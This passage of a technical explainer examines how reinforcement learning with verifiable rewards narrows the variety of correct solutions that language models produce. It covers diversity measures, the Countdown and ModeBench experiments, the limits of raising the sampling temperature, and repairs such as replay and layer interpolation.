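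Whole-answer sharpening and RLVR differ mainly in the reward. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the reward is the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the answer. RLVR rewards correctness instead. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right one 10%. Sharpening with a = 4 makes the wrong answer 625 times as likely as the right one, up from 5 times, while RLVR shifts probability toward the right answer, provided that it is sampled often enough during training.

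### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo sharpening

Even if training produced exact whole-answer sharpening, raising the temperature wouldn't reverse it. Suppose training with a = 2 has lowered the probability of opening A from 0.60 to 0.18. Whole-answer flattening with a = 0.5 would restore it to exactly 0.60, but sampling at T = 2 raises it only to 0.32. No temperature can raise it above 0.50, because B is now the more likely token and changing the temperature doesn't change which token is more likely.

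Sampling at T = 2 exactly reverses sharpening only if the sharpening was applied to each token at T = 0.5. Even flattening the distribution over whole answers wouldn't turn a real RLVR model back into its starting model, because training also changed the odds between right and wrong answers. A higher temperature can still raise the frequency of some solutions that training made rare, but not in their original proportions.

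## Finding which correct solutions training removed

Because pass@k needs only one correct sample, a model can stop using nine of its ten methods for solving a problem and keep the same score. Zhou and Li found something close to this when they compared Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo version on six mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@64 was 75.4% before RLVR and 76.0% after. But the entropy of the first calculation in correct GSM8K answers fell from 0.89 to 0.29, which is equivalent to going from 2.4 equally common first steps to 1.3.

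### Measuring variety among correct answers

Solution coverage is the share of a problem's known correct solutions that appear at least once in the samples. Distinct@k is the expected number of different solution modes among k samples, and it doesn't require a complete list of solutions. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues adapted it from an index that ecologists use for species:

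PCMD = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is each mode's share of the correct answers. Suppose a problem has four solution modes, and three models attempt it:

| Model | Chance of a correct answer | Shares of the four modes | Pass@8 | Distinct@8 | Coverage with 320 samples | PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 5% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 34% | 0.38 | 98% | 0.75 |
| Middling | 40% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 98% | 2.16 | 100% | 0.70 |
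| Accurate | 90% | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100% | 1.21 | 96% | 0.06 |

The accurate model's correct answers are nearly all the same, yet it has a higher distinct@8 than the weak model because it gives many more correct answers. Coverage is high for all three models because a mode that appears once in 320 samples counts as much as one that appears 300 times. Only PCMD measures the spread of correct answers separately from their number. The effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), is 4.0 for the weak model, 3.3 for the middling one and 1.06 for the accurate one.

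To estimate PCMD, evaluators calculate the fraction of pairs of correct samples that use different modes. If four correct samples use one mode and two use another, 8 of the 15 pairs differ, so the estimate is 0.53. PCMD can't be estimated for a problem with fewer than two correct samples.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines the collapse of correct solutions as probability concentrating on fewer modes, not as modes disappearing. A "removed" solution has therefore become too rare to appear in the samples.

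### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

In Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, a program can list every correct expression. Zhou and Li studied two training runs on this puzzle. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with a second model's prediction instead of with a group of other answers. The second was a GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for which they used public checkpoints. For each checkpoint in the table, they drew 320 answers per problem at T = 0.7, on 150 problems for PPO and 135 for GRPO.

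| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 0.268 |

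From step 50 to step 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while coverage fell by two thirds. But the untrained model had a lower pass@256 than either checkpoint, so training first widened the range of problems the model could solve and then narrowed it. Much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format, which fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers followed. The later loss is relative to step 50 rather than the untrained model, so this isn't a crossover like those Yue and colleagues found.

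Coverage also fell on problems that the model could still solve, from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems solved at both step 50 and step 275. The later model still solved 64% of all the problems solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions found at that step.

The PPO evaluation may exaggerate the loss because it allowed only 256 tokens per answer, while training had allowed 1,024. At step 275, only 29% of attempts contained a readable final answer, and nearly all of those were correct. Some of the other attempts might have reached a solution with more tokens. The model also failed 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, and it still solved none of them with up to 2,048 samples each. None of the original 320 samples for these problems contained a readable answer, so the format or the token limit could have caused these failures.

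The GRPO evaluation had a 1,024-token limit, but 94% of the final checkpoint's answers had the right format. Coverage still fell by 43%, so the token limit can't explain the whole pattern.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

A model may stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li call these failures of access and execution. They grouped Countdown solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator, which gives

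chance of a solution with this opening = chance of choosing the opening × chance of finishing correctly from there

To test execution separately, they wrote an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" into the model's answer and let it continue. The table shows how often the PPO model completed a correct solution with the chosen opening.

| Text supplied | Step 50 | Step 275 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No opening | 0.9% | 1.8% |
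| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| First calculation and its result | 10.2% | 27.6% |

When given the first number and operator, the later model finished these solutions more often than the earlier one, so training had improved its ability to complete them even as its range of openings narrowed.

The increase from 1.8% to 21.2% at step 275 may overstate how much the choice of opening matters. Without an opening, this set-up produced a correct solution of any kind only 6.0% of the time, compared with the model's usual 28.5%. Part of the increase may therefore come from getting the model to start calculating at all. In the final GRPO checkpoint, where the set-up didn't lower overall success, the same opening raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

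Better evidence comes from 28 openings that the PPO model had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the step-275 model finished 52.9% of the solutions and the step-50 model finished 47.5%. Choosing the remaining arithmetic at random would have worked about 11.5% of the time. The step-275 model could therefore still finish solutions that it no longer started. On a broader set of 276 never-used openings from other problems, it finished only 8.7%.

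Zhou and Li also measured how training changed the probability of 1,530 correct solutions between steps 25 and 275. Tokens before the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average, while tokens after it became only 1.3 times less likely, which they describe as a 16-fold difference per token on a logarithmic scale. But the opening is only about two tokens long and the rest about eleven, so the opening accounts for roughly three quarters of the total decline.

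A GSM8K question shows the same kind of loss in ordinary mathematics. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5, and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One method works backward: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and 100 ÷ 2 = 50. Another sets up the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110.

Qwen2.5-7B worked backward in 10 of its 59 correct answers. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version never did in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers used the equation. Both models had a perfect pass@64. A true rate of up to about 5% is compatible with zero in 64 attempts, so training may have made the backward method rare rather than removed it.

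Zhou and Li then gave the RLVR model first calculations that only the base model had used. The RLVR model reached a correct answer from them 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown test that the old methods survive, because a model given "110 + 5 = 115" can still switch to a different method, such as setting up an equation.

### The same narrowing in other tasks

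d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench to test for this loss in five kinds of task. For each answer, a program determines whether it is correct and which mode it belongs to.

| Task | What the model must produce | What distinguishes two modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | Colours for a network in which no linked points match | The colours chosen |
| Countdown | An expression that equals the target | The calculation, ignoring order in sums and products |
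| Python factors | A function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned |
| MathIR | A series of moves that solves an equation | The equations along the way |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients |

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO and two related algorithms, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, using five random seeds for each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and Dr. GRPO reduced that number to as few as 22.

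Training also changes which problems have enough correct answers to measure, and this could distort the averages. For graph colouring and PantryPlan, d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore drew 64 new answers per problem and kept only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. Dr. GRPO still lowered PCMD on both tasks in all three models tested.

They also measured seven hosted models released in 2026, with eight answers per problem. The effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If there were only two modes, those figures would correspond to splits of about 92 to 8 and 80 to 20. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between.

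More samples helped little on some tasks. With 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average fewer than four of the several hundred possible modes on the Python task at every difficulty level. On PantryPlan, it found five to seven of about 16 known modes.

These figures can't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of the hosted models to compare. The prompts also asked for a single answer, so a model that always gave the same correct answer was doing what the user asked. On the harder MathIR problems, a more neutral prompt increased the number of modes in eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 0.9.

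### How one correct solution crowds out another

A reward for correctness treats all correct answers alike, but training can still favour the more common ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model with a separate score for each possible outcome. A training step changes each score in proportion to

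probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose correct modes A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one update gives:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.15 | 0.363 |
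| B (correct) | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.10 | 0.230 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.406 |

Both correct modes become more likely, but A gains more because the model samples it more often. The odds of A against B rise from 1.50 to 1.58, which gives A a larger advantage in the next update. If training continues in small steps until 99% of answers are correct, the split between A and B goes from 60:40 to about 83:17.

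Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse onto one outcome inevitable, but in this example the pressure toward collapse fades as the wrong answer disappears, because every reward approaches the average. How far the collapse goes depends on the starting imbalance and how long training lasts. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also counteracts it.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance affects the result. In a group of eight answers, A appears 2.4 times on average and B 1.6 times. B is missing from 17% of groups and A from only 6%. In a small simulation by Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed onto one correct answer even though all the correct answers started with equal probabilities. This happened because that answer was sampled more often early on by chance, and later updates amplified its lead.

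Correct methods can also lose out because they are harder to finish. Zhou and Li derive a similar formula for openings:

change in an opening's score ∝ its probability × (its success rate − average success rate)

Suppose a model chooses one opening 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. It chooses a second opening the other 40% of the time and succeeds in 50% of those. The average success rate is 74%, so the openings' scores change by +0.096 and −0.096 respectively. Training makes the harder opening less likely even though it works half the time. This is a sensible way to raise pass@1, but the model then gets less practice at the harder method.

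### Training that keeps more solutions

Training a model on several solutions to each problem preserves much more variety in Countdown. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model the GRPO run started from, on solutions from their solver. The results below are for the same 135 test problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 0.268 |
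| Fine-tuning, one solution per problem | 12.0% | 85.6% | 0.471 |
| Fine-tuning, up to two | 22.1% | 89.3% | 0.551 |
| Fine-tuning, up to four | 33.3% | 91.6% | 0.709 |
| Fine-tuning, up to eight | 29.3% | 90.3% | 0.766 |

GRPO had the best pass@1, but every fine-tuned model beat it on pass@256 and coverage. The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because the solver provided solutions that had to be discovered during GRPO training. The variety in the fine-tuned models' solutions may not last through later reinforcement learning. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps, the entropy of its responses fell to a very low 0.085.

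Other models have kept their variety through reinforcement learning. Zhou and Li compared several 7-billion-parameter models on the six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 79.5% | 1.24 |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
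| Olmo 3, after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3, after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

The distilled model was slightly more accurate than SimpleRL-Zoo and had much more varied first steps. RLVR after distillation also preserved this variety in a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its pass@1 rose from 70.1% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 63.3% to 73.2% on MATH500, while the entropy of its first calculation rose slightly on GSM8K and fell slightly on MATH500. The entropy figures in the table include wrong answers, so some of the variety may be different mistakes.

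Olmo 3's pass@1 rose by more than 16 points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, while the variety of its first steps changed little. On the cookie problem, it worked backward in 1 of 64 attempts after supervised fine-tuning, 8 after DPO and 6 after RLVR.

Zhou and Li credit the staged training, but their Olmo 3 comparison begins after supervised fine-tuning, where Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity. In the latter study, the RLVR stage changed diversity by only +4 points in the Think model and −5 in the Instruct model, relative to the base model's level. RLVR applied directly to the base model also caused little loss, so the earlier stages don't seem necessary for preserving variety. The measures also differ, since Karouzos and colleagues compared final answers after removing the Think models' reasoning, while Zhou and Li looked at the first calculation.

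A more direct approach changes the training objective to favour an even spread over correct answers. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears. In the example with A and B, the scores then change by +0.4 for A, +0.6 for B and −1.0 for the wrong answer. B catches up with A, and training settles when each has a probability of 0.5. In a simple grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four.

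Lochab and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematics with uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO). It keeps GRPO's total reinforcement for correct answers but gives a larger share to those to which the model currently gives lower probability. In three models, average pass@64 over five benchmarks was 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was 2.0 points lower in one model and almost unchanged in the others. Lochab and colleagues don't report the starting models' scores alongside these, so it's unclear whether UCPO prevents all of the loss or only part.

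For each correct answer, they also measured the share of equations that didn't appear in the other correct answers to the same problem. The average share was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. Adding a general reward for entropy lowered it to 0.154, so encouraging randomness in the text doesn't necessarily produce more ways to solve a problem.

UCPO improved results much less on ModeBench. In a half-billion-parameter model, it raised average PCMD by at most 0.02 over Dr. GRPO, while d'Aliberti and colleagues' own method, which keeps training on a stored example of each mode, raised it by about 0.3. They didn't tune UCPO for the benchmark, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But UCPO also aims for equal probability across individual texts, not across solution modes. If one mode has ten possible wordings and another has only one, equal probability across texts still makes the first mode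 ten times as likely as the second.

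## Testing whether a higher temperature brings lost solutions back

Someone who has only the finished model can't change the objective it was trained on, so the easiest remedy to try is a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the most detailed test so far, raising the temperature let a trained model solve many of the problems it had stopped solving, but it recovered far fewer of the individual solutions.

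### Matching the base model's entropy

When Yue and colleagues raised an RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched its base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's at large k. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

A higher temperature can match the base model's entropy without bringing back the lost solutions, because entropy is averaged over every token. On AMC23, raising the temperature added about 0.25 to that average. Suppose answers are 500 tokens long, and the base model opens with each of four methods equally often while the RLVR model always opens with the same one. Losing that choice lowers the average entropy by less than 0.005 per token. A higher temperature can therefore close almost all of the entropy gap by adding randomness in the middle of calculations, where it doesn't help. The temperature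 that matches entropy also may not be the best one for large k.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a similar test to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes only from a cooler distribution. Raising one trained model's temperature until its entropy returned to its earlier level preserved 11.9 of the 13.5 percentage points it had gained in sampling accuracy. Training also raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points when it always chose the top-scoring token. Cooling can't produce this gain, because temperature doesn't change which token scores highest. If training does more than cool a model, raising the temperature won't fully reverse the effects of training.

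### A temperature sweep on Countdown

Zhou and Li tried 20 sampling settings on their PPO-trained Countdown model at step 275, where it had lost two thirds of the solution coverage it had at step 50. They combined five temperatures from 0.7 to 2.0 with top-p at 0.9 or off and min-p at 0.05 or off, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 problems. These are the ten settings without top-p:

| T | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Coverage | Pass@1, min-p | Pass@64, min-p | Coverage, min-p |
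| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 27.7% | 40.6% | 0.138 | 28.3% | 38.5% | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 26.7% | 43.2% | 0.149 | 27.5% | 40.8% | 0.131 |
| 1.3 | 22.2% | 44.5% | 0.169 | 26.7% | 43.4% | 0.149 |
| 1.6 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 0.184 | 25.6% | 44.8% | 0.165 |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 29.5% | 0.147 | 23.8% | 46.7% | 0.194 |

Their usual setting, T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, gave a pass@1 of 28.4%, a pass@64 of 37.7% and coverage of 0.108. At step 50, the same setting had given a pass@64 of 50.0% and coverage of 0.337. The best result came from T = 2.0 with min-p, and the shares of the loss that it recovered were:

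pass@64: (46.7 − 37.7) / (50.0 − 37.7) = 73%  
coverage: (0.194 − 0.108) / (0.337 − 0.108) = 38%

Pass@64 recovers more than coverage does because it requires only one correct solution per problem. For example, if a model has lost all five of a problem's solutions, it needs to regain only one to count the problem as solved, but all five to restore coverage. Raising the temperature lowered pass@1 by 4.6 points, which matters little to someone with a verifier and 64 attempts.

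Some of this recovery did not require a higher temperature. The usual top-p setting had been removing some of the rarer openings entirely. Turning top-p off at T = 0.7 raised coverage from 0.108 to 0.138, about a third of the total gain, and lowered pass@1 by less than a point.

Heat also did something that extra samples had not. A pass@64 of 46.7% corresponds to about 70 solved problems, whereas the model had solved only 58 in 320 attempts each at the usual setting. At least a dozen problems therefore became solvable. Yet up to 2,048 ordinary samples each had recovered none of the 33 problems lost since step 50. (Some of the dozen may be problems that neither checkpoint had solved before.)

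The 73% and 38% are rough figures. They come from the best of 20 settings, chosen on the same problems used for scoring, which inflates them slightly. The step-50 model might also have found more solutions at a higher temperature, in which case the real loss is bigger and the recovered shares are smaller. Many of the late model's answers had no readable result, so part of the gain may come from the higher temperature helping the model finish its answers.

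If a hosted model's provider accepts a temperature setting only with reasoning turned off, turning it off may lose more solutions than the higher temperature recovers. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that disabling reasoning lowered both accuracy and the number of correct modes in every hosted model they tested this way.

### Why heating the whole answer backfires

As in the earlier toy calculation, a higher temperature makes a rare solution easier to start but harder to finish. Suppose a solution's opening has a probability of 0.001, and each of the next 200 steps is right with probability 0.99. At every point the model chooses between two tokens, and any wrong choice ruins the solution.

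At T = 2, the opening becomes about 31 times as likely. But the probability of each later step drops from 0.99 to 0.909, so the chance of completing the solution falls from 13% to about 5 in a billion.

| How the model samples | Chance of the opening | Chance of finishing | Attempts per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1 throughout | 0.1% | 13.4% | about 7,500 |
| T = 2 throughout | 3.1% | 0.0000005% | about 7 billion |
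| T = 2 for the opening, then T = 1 | 3.1% | 13.4% | about 240 |
| Opening supplied, then T = 1 | 100% | 13.4% | about 7.5 |

In this example, even T = 1.1 does worse than T = 1. A higher temperature works well when it applies only to the opening, but an ordinary temperature setting applies to every token.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the later steps are. If each is right with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.99, sampling at T = 2 throughout makes the solution about four times as likely as sampling at T = 1. The result also depends on the solution's length. Zhou and Li note that only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening in Countdown, compared with hundreds in ordinary mathematics problems. This makes Countdown a favourable test, and a sweep that recovers 38% of coverage there may recover much less on long proofs.

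Min-p protects the later steps by deleting unlikely tokens, but it deletes rare openings as well as mistakes. If the software applies it after temperature, a min-p of 0.05 at T = 2 keeps only tokens that were at least 1/400 as likely as the most likely token at T = 1. This removes the wrong token at any step that is right 99.9% of the time. It also removes the opening in the example, which is about a thousand times less likely than its rival, so that opening would never be sampled. The setting that did best on Countdown can therefore recover moderately rare openings but not very rare ones.

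### What no temperature can change

Even with unlimited samples, heat can't restore an arbitrary earlier distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, proves this for whole-answer temperature. For any two answers a and b,

odds of a against b at temperature T = (original odds)^(1/T)

Odds above 1 stay above 1 at every temperature, so the order of the answers never changes. As T rises, the probabilities of all the answers the model could already give move closer to equal, but an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

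The paper illustrates this with a model whose six possible answers have steadily falling probabilities and a target with peaks at both ends. The target is as varied as four equally likely answers. A temperature of about 1.5 gives the model the same amount of variety:

| Answer | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 1.5 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 12% | 15% | 5% |
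| 4 | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| 6 | 2% | 5% | 30% |

The heated model matches the target's entropy but spreads its probability over the answers differently. If the target were the model before training and answer 6 were a method that training had suppressed, heating would restore only a sixth of that method's original share. Because two models can have equal entropy and very different answers, the test by Yue and colleagues can't settle whether a higher temperature brings lost solutions back.

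Without truncation, hardly any answer has a probability of exactly zero, so the paper adds a practical bound. If a group of answers has total probability ε, the chance of seeing any of them in M samples is at most M × ε. For example, if ε is one in a billion, the chance of seeing any of them in a thousand samples is at most one in a million. A higher temperature may raise ε, but it also raises the probability of rare wrong answers in the same way.

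Real decoders apply temperature token by token, which can change the ranking of whole answers, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A leads to one ending with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, while B has only one ending. The likeliest answer through A has a probability of 42%, just ahead of 40% for the answer through B. At T = 2, the answer through A falls to 33% and the answer through B rises to 45%, because the path through A includes a second uncertain choice where the likelier option loses probability.

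*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) shows that the two methods nearly agree when the choice of next token has little effect on what text can follow.

Token-level temperature preserves the ranking of possible next tokens at each step, which limits how likely a low-ranked token can become. The fifth-ranked token cannot exceed 20% probability, because the four above it are always at least as likely. If training has pushed a solution's opening token down to fiftieth place, that token cannot exceed 2% at any temperature.

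### Controlling variety during preference training

Preference training can narrow a model's output too, and Slocum and colleagues looked for a remedy that acts on whole answers. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does two jobs at once: it rewards varied output, and it discourages answers that the starting model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each job its own weight and maximises

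average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy measures how unlikely the trained model's answers are, on average, under the starting model. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. Raising α alone changes the ideal answer probabilities to those of ordinary training raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to 1. This builds a whole-answer temperature of T = α/β into the weights.

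The difference can be enormous. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another, and the starting model finds them equally likely. With β = 0.1, the ideal odds are 4^(1/α) to 1:

| α | Whole-answer temperature | Odds for the majority's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 (ordinary training) | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 |

At α = 1, the model's answers match the split among people. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of α worked best in practice. Some disagreement in preference data is noise, and favouring the majority filters it out.

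For chat, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SPL and with DPO, then compared SPL at whole-answer temperatures from 1 to 11 with DPO at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than plain temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of them, it also beat DPO with top-p, min-p and top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. In one demonstration, where the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more, but some broke down into non-words. SPL at a whole-answer temperature of 2 added variety with far less damage to the text.

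The mathematics experiment used the 128-sample set-up described earlier. SPL didn't help on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL's success rate with 128 samples was 10% higher than that of DPO and 4% higher than that of heated DPO. SPL needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128, and 106 to match heated DPO's. The hard group is only part of a 200-problem sample, so the lead over heated DPO could reflect a difference of only a few problems.

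SPL at a whole-answer temperature of 1.2 did reasonably well in every test, unlike DPO at a token temperature of 1.2. This fits the toy calculation, in which raising the token temperature hurts answers because small errors accumulate across tokens. Slocum and colleagues also observe that token-level temperature works well for multiple-choice answers, where the model has to get only one token right.

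SPL still isn't a way to recover particular solutions. It requires training the model, and whole-answer temperature keeps the order of answers, so a suppressed method would still rank below the most likely one. The experiments measured success and general diversity, but not how many correct methods remained.

### Other repairs

Zhou and Li compared several repairs to their late Countdown model on 100 problems they hadn't used for tuning, drawing 64 samples per problem.

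| Repair | Pass@1 | Coverage | Change in coverage (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.8% | 0.111 | |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 0.125 | +0.014 (0.000 to 0.038) |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 0.104 | −0.007 (−0.017 to 0.002) |
| Raise the temperature to 1.0 | 26.4% | 0.127 | +0.016 (0.007 to 0.027) |
| Mix in step-50 token scores while reasoning | 27.7% | 0.124 | +0.013 (0.004 to 0.026) |
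| Interpolate late layers with step 50 | 30.5% | 0.152 | +0.041 (0.020 to 0.069) |
| Take half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 0.211 | +0.100 (0.059 to 0.147) |

Layer interpolation replaces the weights of layers 20 to 28 with a blend of their values at steps 50 and 275. It raised coverage by 37% with no loss of pass@1, so it is the most attractive repair for someone who wants both. It is a targeted form of weight averaging, which Dang and colleagues had applied to reasoning models in 2025. Zhou and Li suggest that averaging helps because it restores ways of starting a solution that the later model had stopped using, while keeping that model's better arithmetic. Their result is consistent with this explanation, but it comes from a single training run.

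The comparison in the table is unfair to temperature. Zhou and Li count raising the temperature as a failure and mixing token scores as a success, although the two add about the same coverage and differ by only 1.3 points of pass@1. They also compared the repairs with T = 1.0 rather than with the much stronger setting from their own sweep, T = 2.0 with min-p. That setting added 0.086 to coverage in the sweep, twice what layer interpolation adds here, though with 320 samples per problem instead of 64.

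Taking half the samples from the early checkpoint gave by far the most coverage. The mixture's pass@1 is low because it averages the scores of a strong model and a weak one, but this doesn't matter when a verifier checks every sample. The step-50 model alone had a higher pass@64 than the step-275 model, so a developer who plans to draw many samples should keep early checkpoints.

Outsiders rarely have a model's early checkpoints, but they can often use a second model. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two independently trained models together covered more correct modes than either did alone, because they had collapsed onto different answers. Combining models works even when neither accepts a temperature setting.

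#### Supplying the opening

Supplying openings avoids the problem with a higher temperature because it changes only the start of the answer. Zhou and Li divided a fixed token budget evenly among the openings that could work according to their solver. Coverage was 0.077 higher than with ordinary resampling. At step 50, when the model still produced varied openings on its own, the same approach gave no significant advantage.

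The cue has to be specific. In another test, giving the late model only the first number or a general plan left it at its baseline, but giving it a completed first calculation helped a great deal. Bad openings also waste attempts. On the problems lost since step 50, the model found a valid solution 22.7% of the time after a failed attempt followed by a workable opening, but only 6.9% of the time after an opening that couldn't work.

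Even with no opening after the failed attempt, the model succeeded 11.7% of the time on problems that up to 2,048 ordinary samples had not solved. These problems were clearly within the model's ability, and some needed little more than a second try within the same answer.

Openings are easy to list in Countdown, since four numbers and four operators give at most 16. An ordinary mathematics problem has no such list, so a user would have to take openings from another model, the starting model or a textbook.

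#### Training the solutions back in

Replay keeps solutions from disappearing during training. The method of d'Aliberti and colleagues stores the first correct example found of each mode, up to 16 per problem, and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weight, so the model trains as much on a mode found once as on one found a thousand times. With a half-billion-parameter model on the easiest level of ModeBench, replay combined with the MaxRL algorithm raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes.

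Equal weighting accounts for part of this. In graph colouring, replaying modes equally recovered about 0.6 more modes per problem than replaying them in proportion to how often the model found them, and it raised pass@8 by 6.6 points.

They also compared replay with tuning the temperature. They took eight answers from each model and then changed the task, for example by removing an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. When none of the eight worked, these models found a new answer in fewer extra attempts than ordinary RLVR models, even those sampled at a tuned temperature.

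Replay can't store a solution that training never samples, and it needs a program that recognises different modes. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves only the variety that model already had. On average, this penalty lowered accuracy more than replay did at the same diversity, but it did better on the Python and snack-planning tasks, where the starting model was already varied.

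*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) takes a model whose entropy has collapsed, trains it to imitate its own output distribution at a higher temperature, and then resumes reinforcement learning at the ordinary temperature. The resulting model did better than one that simply continued training and one that sampled its training answers at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature may be more useful during training than when sampling final answers, because later training can remove the errors it introduces. It has not yet been shown that the model recovers the particular solutions it had lost.

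### Telling rare solutions from unreachable ones

A model may still be able to produce a solution that a temperature sweep failed to find. Step 3 of the following procedure needs an open-weight model, but most of the other steps work with any model that can continue a partial answer.

1. Write down the solution you are looking for and a rule for recognising it. Samples from the starting model are a good source.
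2. Draw as many ordinary samples as you can afford, with truncation off. If none of n samples contains the solution, its probability is probably below 3/n. Repeat the draw to make sure. When Zhou and Li did this, 336 of the 337 openings missing from 512 samples were also missing from the next 512.
3. Have the model score the written solution. Multiplying its token probabilities gives the chance of that exact text, however small, without any sampling. Other wordings add to this, so treat it as a minimum. In the Countdown run, training made correct solutions about 100,000 times less likely on average (a geometric mean), a change that sampling could hardly have measured.
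4. Look at where the probability is lost. One or two very unlikely tokens near the start suggest that the model no longer chooses the method. Many slightly unlikely tokens throughout suggest that it has trouble carrying the method out.
5. Supply the opening and let the model continue at its normal temperature. Compare its success rate with guessing and with the starting model given the same opening, and check that it doesn't switch to another method.
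6. Multiply the chance of the opening by the chance of finishing. If the model picks the opening once in 10,000 attempts and then succeeds half the time, the solution should appear about once in 20,000 samples. It is rare, and a budget of 60,000 samples would very probably include it.
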